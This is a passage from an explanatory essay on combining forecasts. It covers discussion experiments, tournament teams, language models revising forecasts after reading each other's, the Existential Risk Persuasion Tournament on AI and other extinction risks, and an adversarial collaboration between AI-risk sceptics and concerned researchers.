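When each person had four neighbours, the error fell by 11%, and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. People with worse first answers tended to change them more, even compared with people whose answers were equally far from their neighbours'. Dalkey proposed that Delphi works this way, with better-informed people keeping their answers while the rest change theirs. In the centralised groups, the central person's answer affected the result more than anyone else's, and could make it better or worse.

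An organiser who wanted to put someone accurate at the centre could not have known whom to choose in this experiment, because people who did well on one type of question were hardly more likely to do well on another. The best geopolitical forecasters, by contrast, tend to stay good from one year to the next.

The Zurich students also gave everyone equal influence when they saw the group average, yet they gained little. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that whether influence helps depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* makes a similar case. In the example of Ines and Tomas, compromise can help or harm depending on who moves. If the one who said 120 stays put and the other moves from 60 to 90, their average rises from 90 to 105,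 which is closer to the correct answer of 100. If the one who said 60 stays put and the other moves from 120 to 90, the average falls to 75, which is further away.

### Letting groups talk

These experiments leave out most of what people do in a meeting, because participants share numbers without giving reasons. In 2015, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested discussion on an audience of 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. They asked eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower or the number of goals in the 2010 football World Cup, and gave people 20 seconds to write down each answer. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

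Many people handed in incomplete papers or none, so the main results come from 280 complete groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. On the questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%, so answering a second time can't explain the improvement.

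Shared errors limit what extra people can add to an average, so a crowd of 1,400 may be little better than one of a few dozen. This makes it less remarkable that 20 people who talk can beat 1,400 who don't. Beating the crowd takes a smaller shared error, and the groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers. Comparing groups with their own members is a fairer measure of what discussion adds. Three or more group answers were better than the average of the same number of people's first answers, but one or two were not.

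Discussion made answers within each group more alike and the groups more different from one another. Averaging five revised answers from five different groups was therefore much more accurate than averaging five from the same group. It was even more accurate than averaging everyone's first answers.

Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* calls the result compelling but notes that a minute is not long for five people to discuss anything, and that a live event reveals little about what the groups did. He would like another research team to replicate it. The missing papers are another weakness because groups that filled in every answer may have been more careful than the rest. That would limit how widely the result applies, but the discussed answers and the averages still come from the same people.

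Navajas's laboratory has since replicated the result in a study that recorded what people said. In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (2025), Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues put 500 people into online chatrooms of four. The groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on a standardised scale, compared with 1.18 for the averages of their members' first answers.

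Ten raters then read the conversations. Some groups mainly compared their numbers and settled on a number in between. Others set their numbers aside and broke the problem into parts. For the Eiffel Tower, a group might reason that it is about as tall as a 100-storey building and that a storey is about 3.5 metres high, which gives 350 metres, 26 more than the true height. Groups that reasoned this way more had lower errors, though the correlation was only 0.20. They had not been more accurate before they talked.

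A correlation could still reflect some other difference between the groups, so Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues randomly assigned half of 60 new groups to break the problems down and the other half to combine their first answers. The groups that broke the problems down did better, by 0.26 standard deviations according to Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*. If errors were normally distributed, a group that broke the problems down would beat a group that combined first answers about 57% of the time. People who broke the problems down alone did not get the same benefit, perhaps because nobody was there to question a bad assumption about the height of a storey.

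*Democratic Forecast* (Dezecache, Dockendorff and colleagues, 2022) tested whether discussion also helps with questions whose answers nobody can yet know, unlike the height of the Eiffel Tower, which someone in the group might half remember. Small groups of untrained citizens discussed and agreed on predictions, and the discussion made people's individual predictions significantly more accurate. The average of two agreed predictions was more accurate than the average of 100 individual ones. This extends the Buenos Aires result to forecasts, but the two projects share an author, so it is not quite the independent replication that Stafford wanted. The figure of 100 needs the same caution as the figure of 1,400.

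### Teams in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project ran a longer and more realistic test inside the IARPA tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the test's first two years, which covered 199 questions. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could update their forecasts whenever they liked.

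In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 people. Team members could share news, explain their forecasts and criticise each other's on a website. The project also randomly gave some forecasters in each condition about 45 minutes of training. In the second year, it dropped the condition in which people worked alone but saw the distribution of others' forecasts. The table shows average Brier scores for forecasters without training.

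| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

In both years, team members' scores in the middle of a question's life were about 18% better than those of people working alone. In the last week they were 29% better in the first year and 38% better in the second. Seeing other people's numbers also helped, but much less, which suggests that sharing reasons and news mattered more. The team members' advantage remained when Mellers and colleagues allowed for how late people forecast and how often they updated, so those differences do not fully explain it.

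Teams also received instructions on how to explain a forecast and criticise one constructively, so the experiment tests discussion combined with some coaching. Teams of superforecasters did better still, scoring 0.25, 0.19 and 0.07 over the three periods, but the project had chosen their members for accuracy. Their lead over ordinary teams therefore reflects both their skill and the effect of working together.

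#### How much of the advantage would averaging remove?

All these figures are averages of individual scores, but an organiser with hundreds of solo forecasts would average the forecasts rather than pick one at random. Suppose three solo forecasters say 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores average 0.233. If three team members all say 70%, their scores average 0.18, which is 23% better. But the mean of the solo forecasts is also 70%, so the organiser would get the same forecast from either group.

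Part of the teams' lead is of this kind. The blog Entropic Thoughts summarises a 2021 paper by Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers that splits forecasting errors into bias, noise and lack of information. The summary gives Brier scores of 0.19 for trained individuals and 0.14 for team members. Less noise accounts for 0.03 of the 0.05 difference, and better information and less bias account for 0.01 each. Both Brier scores are lower than those in the table, perhaps because they count only one of the two squared errors.

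If the noise is independent between forecasters, averaging many forecasts removes it whether or not the forecasters talk. On that assumption, about two-fifths of the team advantage would remain in a comparison of averages. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, and it would be too low if solo forecasters share some noise.

Extremizing would narrow the gap further because it provides some of the same benefit as discussion. Mellers and colleagues credit both, saying that statistics and psychology together produced the tournament's best forecasts two years in a row. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2016) also uses tournament data, but it mainly compares team forecasts with a prediction market. Traders respond to each other's prices, so that comparison can't isolate what discussion adds to a simple average.

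### Confidence and who gets heard

Discussion usually gives more say to people who sound sure, whereas an average counts everyone equally. Giving confident people more say helps only if they have reason to be sure.

*Wise teamwork* (Silver, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) compared each group's answers after discussion with the average of its members' first answers. Its two laboratory studies included 969 face-to-face discussions of questions with numerical answers. Groups were less likely to benefit from discussion if they had poor *collective calibration*, meaning that their members' confidence did not closely match their accuracy.

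Suppose the true value is again 100, and Ines, Tomas and Marta say 100, 60 and 50. Their average is 70. If the group gives half the weight to its most confident member and a quarter to each of the others, its answer will be 77.5 if that member is Ines and 65 if it is Marta. Discussion is therefore more accurate than averaging if Ines is the most confident and less accurate if Marta is, even though the group has the same knowledge in both cases.

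Ines, Tomas and Marta could all be far too sure of themselves, and the group would still do well as long as Ines was the surest. An organiser can get some idea of this in advance by asking a few practice questions with known answers and checking whether the most confident people are right more often. Bolger and colleagues' results suggest that she shouldn't assume the group will do well, because the less confident people in their Delphi-style experiment were no readier to change their minds than the more confident ones.

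### Language models that read each other's forecasts

Language models allow a cleaner test of some of these ideas, because a researcher can choose how alike the group members are and what each one knows. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. In groups of three, each model first forecast alone, then read all three forecasts with their reasons, criticised them and forecast again.

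Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one of these models. In half the conditions, every model received the same three pieces of background information, and in the other half each received a different piece. Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69.

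| Group | Before reading | After reading | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Same model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Same model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Reading each other's forecasts improved the mixed groups by about 4%. For the second group, this meant that the typical probability it gave to what happened rose from 60.6% to 61.8%. Copies of the same model gained nothing and may have got slightly worse. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies make correlated mistakes, so another copy's forecast doesn't give a model an independent view.

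The evidence is weak. Only one of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and a standard correction for four comparisons would raise it to about 0.07. No group answered twice without reading the others' forecasts. The groups of copies partly make up for this, since they also had a second look at the question and did not improve.

The experiment was meant to test whether discussion helps more when each member has private evidence, but it couldn't, because the background information made no significant difference to the models' first forecasts, even when a model received all three pieces. Models can't gain by pooling information that isn't useful. In Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks, by contrast, the facts split among the members determined the right answer, and groups did far better once members had shared them. Forecasting questions probably lie between these extremes,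 because most facts about a future event change its probability only a little.

Schneider and Schramm also tested only one round of reading and revising. Mansuri and colleagues' work on hidden disagreement is a reason to doubt that more rounds alone would help much.

### Choosing between a meeting and an average

Groups gain most from talking when members have private evidence. Graefe and Armstrong compared four methods using students who had little of it, and the methods gave similar results. Tournament teams could find new evidence every day and divide the search among their members. An organiser who doesn't know how much private evidence her panel has can get a clue from the predictions used in pivoting.

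Private evidence also helps a group only if the other members can tell that it is right. Anyone can check a calculation about storeys or look up whether a temporary truce counts as a ceasefire, so one person with a *demonstrable answer* can persuade a whole group. When nobody can demonstrate an answer, members have to rely on confidence, and the group depends on its collective calibration.

The organiser controls *independence between groups*. Suppose she has 30 forecasters, and discussion leaves people in the same group with errors that have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula for the effective number, one discussion among all 30 gives her the equivalent of 1.2 independent forecasters, while six groups of five give her the equivalent of 7.1 if the groups' errors are independent of each other. Real groups share some errors, so the gain would be smaller, but splitting the panel requires no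 extra resources. It also protects her if one group follows a confident member who is wrong.

Most of these conditions are hard to meet for an event without precedent. Tournament teams had more news to share as a question went on. Their advantage in Brier score was between 0.02 and 0.08 in a question's first week and between 0.05 and 0.10 in its last, depending on the kind of training. People forecasting a catastrophe by 2100 remain in a position like that of the first week, with little news to share. They may also have read the same few books and papers, which would leave them less private evidence to exchange and cause even groups that never meet to share errors.

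Breaking the question into parts may also help less. This works for the height of the Eiffel Tower because people who don't know it still know roughly how high a storey is. For a war fought with weapons that don't exist yet, each part may be as uncertain as the whole. An organiser also can't check whether confident people are right more often about such events. She can test them on questions that resolve within months, but those who are rightly confident about next month's elections may not be the right people to trust about the next century.

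Even when nobody knows the outcome, discussion can still reveal that two forecasters mean different things by "catastrophe", or that one of them has multiplied two probabilities wrongly.

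## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: four months of argument with little movement

In the summer of 2021, Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for a grant to ask experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity's survival. Karger told 80,000 Hours that they had found estimates scattered through books, think-tank reports and a hurried conference survey, but no systematic attempt to ask a large group such questions. They also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. Their research group, the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, and after four months of argument neither side had changed the other's views much.

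### Who took part

The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. To find the experts, the organisers contacted university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and analysts chose among them based on their publications and work history. The 80 they chose were 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate.

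The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Many experts therefore arrived with views they had already worked out on a subject that was newer to most superforecasters.

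### The four stages

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes how the organisers brought the two groups together.

| Stage | Who could exchange reasons | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Forecast alone |
| 2 | Experts with experts, superforecasters with superforecasters | Discussed the questions in teams and revised their forecasts |
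| 3 | Experts and superforecasters, in merged teams | Discussed the questions again and revised |
| 4 | The same merged teams, which could now read other teams' forecasts and discussions | Revised for the last time |

As in the IDEA protocol, everyone made a private forecast first, and nobody had to agree on a single number. Participants then exchanged views online in writing. They had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words.

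The tournament had 59 questions, many of which asked about several dates. Everyone answered the questions about existential risks, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI progress. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to human extinction. They defined a *catastrophe* as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Extinction* meant a fall in the population to below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. These detailed definitions made the two sides less likely to disagree merely because they meant different things.

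### Rewards for forecasts that nobody can score in time

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, and humanity's survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose Ines gives a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and Tomas gives 0.38%. If humanity survives, she will have given that outcome 97% and he 99.62%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 in his favour.

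The organisers therefore rewarded results they could measure sooner. They offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and explored bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

Rewarding people for predicting each other's forecasts is called *reciprocal scoring*. Suppose Ines gives her own forecast of 3% and separately predicts that the median forecast of a skilled group will be 1%. Once the group's forecasts are in, the organiser can score her prediction against the actual median, for example 0.38%, without waiting until 2100.

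The method relies on people expecting others to look for the truth. If Ines thinks the other forecasters are careful and well informed, she can best predict their answer by working out what the evidence supports, because she expects them to do the same. But if she thinks they will all repeat a figure from an old survey, she earns more by predicting that figure, however poor it is.

Reciprocal scoring also gives Ines no reason to use evidence that only she has. Unlike pivoting, it rewards her for predicting the others' forecasts accurately, and the best prediction leaves out whatever the others don't know. Astral Codex Ten notes that experiments have validated the technique, but success on questions that researchers can check within a few years doesn't guarantee success on forecasts for 2100.

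In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. This favours the lower estimates if predicting others is a sign of good judgment. But people who assume others think as they do will also score well if their own view is common. This may explain part of the result, since there were more superforecasters than experts and more of them stayed to the end.

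### What the two groups believed in 2022

These were the median forecasts for 2100. For individual risks, the expert column gives the forecasts of specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.3 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6.7 |
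| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | About the same | About 1 |

In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But in odds, they disagreed about nuclear extinction almost as much as about extinction caused by AI.

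The experts agreed with the superforecasters about asteroids and similar dangers. This counts against Karger's earlier idea that the experts might give higher numbers for everything, perhaps because they were worse at judging small probabilities. The groups also gave similar answers to other questions with a clear historical record, such as how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed most about events without precedent, where the choice of a starting point matters more.

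Forecasters who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. A general belief about how fragile the world is could explain this pattern, and so could a habit of giving high or low numbers to unlikely events. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain why someone would worry more about pandemics.

The groups disagreed less about how fast AI would improve. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that global economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. In their discussions, the more worried participants expected faster progress, more difficulty in making AI systems act on human values, and wider use of powerful systems even if they were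 dangerous. The less worried expected technical limits, regulation or collective restraint to reduce the danger.

After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person across most tasks, would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction caused by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. In log odds, this closes a little under half of the gap to the experts' 3%. The experts' estimate would probably rise under the same assumption, so disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains less than half of the difference.

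#### How much weight the numbers can bear

In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's staff, commenting personally on its announcement, thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already considered the subject and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

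The gap matters when people use these forecasts to make decisions. Clancy wanted to know whether speeding up science is worthwhile if it also helps people create deadly viruses. He calculated that the annual risk of extinction implied by the experts' forecasts was about 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'. Using the experts' figures, the danger can outweigh the benefits of faster science if the long-run future is valuable enough, but using the superforecasters' figures, the long-run future would have to be extremely valuable. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' figures but considers both.

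### How little the forecasts moved

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. According to the institute's announcement, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, despite the payments for persuasion. The medians in the table are final forecasts, so the roughly eightfold gap on AI extinction remained after all four stages.

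Substantial convergence would have been easy to see. If the experts and superforecasters had met halfway in log odds, both groups would have ended at about 1.1%. The experts would have cut their estimate by almost two-thirds, and the superforecasters would have nearly tripled theirs.

Karger told 80,000 Hours that the organisers had too little data from the start of the tournament to measure convergence on the shorter-run questions, which he called a flaw in the project. It is therefore unclear whether participants learned from each other about AI progress while keeping their estimates of extinction risk.

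The institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them kept their forecasts. By then, at least one forecast seemed to have failed. The superforecasters' median for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Astral Codex Ten cites a leaked estimate of $63 million for GPT-4 alone. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% over roughly the same period. Different people may have answered at different times, so the comparison is rough, but the rise suggests that many forecasters thought the news was relevant.

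### Why did nobody persuade anybody?

Ideal reasoners who share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's forecasts could not have such a lasting gap between them. The participants didn't meet all of those conditions, but there are several possible reasons why months of discussion had so little effect.

#### Looking for confirmation

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were *boundedly rational*, meaning that they reasoned with limited time and ability and took shortcuts. A forecaster who looks only for evidence that supports her view risks an embarrassing failure on a question about next year, but not on one about 2100, so on the later question she has less reason to look for evidence against her view.

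Two of their findings fit this account. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk.

The first pattern could also arise without bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses human abilities should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second pattern is better evidence of bias, but even ideal reasoners lean towards their own view when they predict other people's views, because whatever persuaded them may have persuaded others. Months of reading other people's forecasts should have removed much of this lean, so the pattern is stronger evidence of bias if the participants made these predictions late in the tournament. Neither pattern explains why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts.

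#### Fatigue and dropping out

About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If these rates apply to the original groups, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters remained, so many superforecasters would have had few experts to argue with in the later stages.

A group's median can also change because people drop out, even if nobody changes their mind. If five experts give 1%, 2%, 3%, 8% and 10%, their median is 3%. If the two lowest leave, it becomes 8%. A fair test of persuasion has to compare the same people's forecasts before and after the discussion.

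Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described the process as tiring. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten most of the details. Another said that the experts and superforecasters met only after months of work, when posting on the forum was no longer required. That participant thought other causes of the lack of movement mattered more, including biases on both sides.

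Fatigue probably reduced real discussion, but it can't fully explain why forecasts moved so little, because the most active participants rarely changed their minds either. A 2023 follow-up, in which 22 people discussed only AI, also produced little convergence.

#### Too many questions and too little conversation

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he writes that he would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

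McCluskey did make some progress with one participant, who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. After McCluskey referred him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the participant came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected the participant had other objections that never came up. He guessed that about half of the remaining disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century.

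Written comments may have been a poor medium for finding such objections. One commenter had wanted to arrange calls, and said they had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they ever had in a comment thread with long delays between replies. Another would have liked teams of three to five people rather than a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

McCluskey also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the small fraction of participants he encountered. The organisers say the experts included well-published AI researchers, but if those researchers were in other teams or had dropped out, they couldn't have informed the superforecasters he was trying to persuade.

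#### Team loyalty

One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. The second stage, when everyone worked with people from their own side, could have encouraged this and polarized the two groups. The final forecasts alone can't show whether this happened, because the groups could have reached the same gap by polarizing in the second stage and converging a little in the third, or by never moving.

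#### Who had signed up

Recruitment from effective altruism may partly explain why the experts' estimates were high, though it doesn't by itself explain why they stayed high. Some of these experts had probably read the same books and met the same people, so their errors may be correlated. Experts who had spent their careers on a danger may also have found it harder to conclude that it was small.

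One commenter proposed that the experts who agreed to join such an unusual project were more open to unorthodox beliefs than their colleagues, and so might accept arguments about AI that others dismiss. Joining was less unusual for the superforecasters, who had often entered tournaments before. The high dropout rate among experts is only weak support for the commenter's explanation, because experts may have been busier. Personality tests could check it.

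The background material on AI may also have influenced people. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. People who had no number of their own could have anchored on that figure, though the superforecasters ended far below it.

#### Could the gap be chance?

Reviewers in The Unjournal's *Evaluation of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), a public assessment of the organisers' report, wanted more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal later commented that the journal version had not adopted several major suggestions, including this one. It based that comment on a language model's comparison of the two versions and warned that it might be wrong.

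Better statistics would help most with small groups, such as the 12 nuclear experts, and with modest changes between stages, but they would probably not remove the main disagreement. For extinction from any cause, one commenter calculated that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was about twice the lower end for the superforecasters and three times for most groups of experts. Chance differences in who signed up are therefore unlikely to explain a sixfold gap between the medians, though such intervals don't account for biased recruitment.

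The most convincing explanation for the small movement is that the two sides began with different assumptions about unprecedented events and saw little evidence during the tournament that could test them. The format and fatigue also made it harder to find exactly where they disagreed. A better format might have helped them understand each other better without changing their forecasts much.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

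By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 short-run questions out of the 172 questions counted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| Outcome that occurred | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
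|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. The combined likelihood ratio in the experts' favour would be about 65 if the four outcomes were independent, but the same advances in language models raised all these scores, so the results are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than four. They are evidence about how fast AI improves, which was only part of the dispute about extinction.

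The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In all these examples, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

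The two groups were about equally accurate overall, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. Both experts and superforecasters easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-changing quantities.

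Participants' short-run accuracy was also not significantly related to their estimates of long-run risk, so trusting those who scored best would not settle the dispute. This test is limited because it covers only 38 questions, and a forecaster who understands slow trends in energy prices may know little about what an unprecedented AI system would do.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If forecasters' scores were normally distributed, this would move a typical forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The organisers can't calculate how much discussion changed accuracy, because too few people answered the short-run questions at the start.

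#### What later forecasts could show

In 2025, the institute announced a panel that would track experts' predictions of AI progress over several years. Repeated forecasts can show whether people respond to news that arrives after a discussion ends. But forecasts of progress can't show whether experts and superforecasters still disagree about extinction. In 2022, the two groups' dates for advanced AI were only 14 years apart, while their odds of extinction caused by AI differed by a factor of eight.

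The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. For one of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom will judge whether AGI exists by then. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.09.

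## Adversarial collaboration: looking for what would settle the dispute

The XPT rewarded participants for persuading each other, but few changed their minds. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree instead work together to find evidence that could settle their dispute, and each side says in advance which results would count against it. Nobody has to change their mind during the discussion, but everyone commits to doing so later if the evidence goes against them.

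### How the method works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method among scientists, who usually argue through published critiques and replies. He considered that practice a waste of effort, according to *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*. The details vary, but a typical collaboration has five steps:

1. Each side describes the other's view, to show that it can do so without caricature.
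2. Together they design a test for which their views predict different results.
3. Before anyone sees the data, each side writes down its prediction and the results that would move it towards the other side.
4. They run the test, often with a neutral arbiter who settles disputes about the design.
5. They publish the results together, along with any disagreements that remain.

Without the third step, people who dislike a result can usually find some fault in the test afterwards. In their dispute about the troop movement, Ines and Tomas could both write down, before opening the draft agreement, that they will forecast 57% if it freezes the front line and 25% if it restores the old border.

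Scientific disputes are usually harder to settle than this. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a peripheral part of those theories. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* points out that one or two joint experiments won't end a ten-year debate, and both sides have to want to collaborate.

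### What scientists who tried it say

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars, including three arbiters, from 13 such projects. They asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% of the scholars reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that both sides now understood better when each theory holds. One team found that a choice in its own analysis had helped cause the original contradiction.

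None of the 29 said the results had favoured their opponent, but five complained that their opponent had not changed their mind enough. If the projects had produced clear winners and everyone had judged the results fairly, some of the 29 should have reported losing. Isch and colleagues suggest that winners may have been more willing to reply, that the projects may rarely produce clear victories, or that people interpreted the results in their own favour.

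Of the 29 survey respondents, 27 said they would take part in another adversarial collaboration, nine of them only in the right circumstances. Most thought the work was better than their other research, and serious conflicts were rare. The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because every respondent came from a project that had been published or was nearly finished. Respondents recommended choosing open-minded opponents, finding an arbiter both sides trust and writing down agreements before starting. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

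Language models may be able to do some of the preparation. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues examined whether the models could organise the information, structure the debate and propose experiments.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used the method to study the disagreement about AI that the XPT had left unresolved. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with a good knowledge of AI.

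The participants forecast whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Nobody can run an experiment on that question, so they looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
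|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. The concerned group's median odds went from 333 times the sceptics' to 208 times. Part of this small convergence came from events outside the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

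In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, later published in *Risk Analysis*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) describe their work as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration. In the original project, they considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the long run, and different worldviews.

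### Did they fail to understand each other?

Some critics of the XPT thought that its participants had spent too little time on AI or had never met a good advocate of the other view. The second project gave its participants more time and more contact with advocates of the other view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

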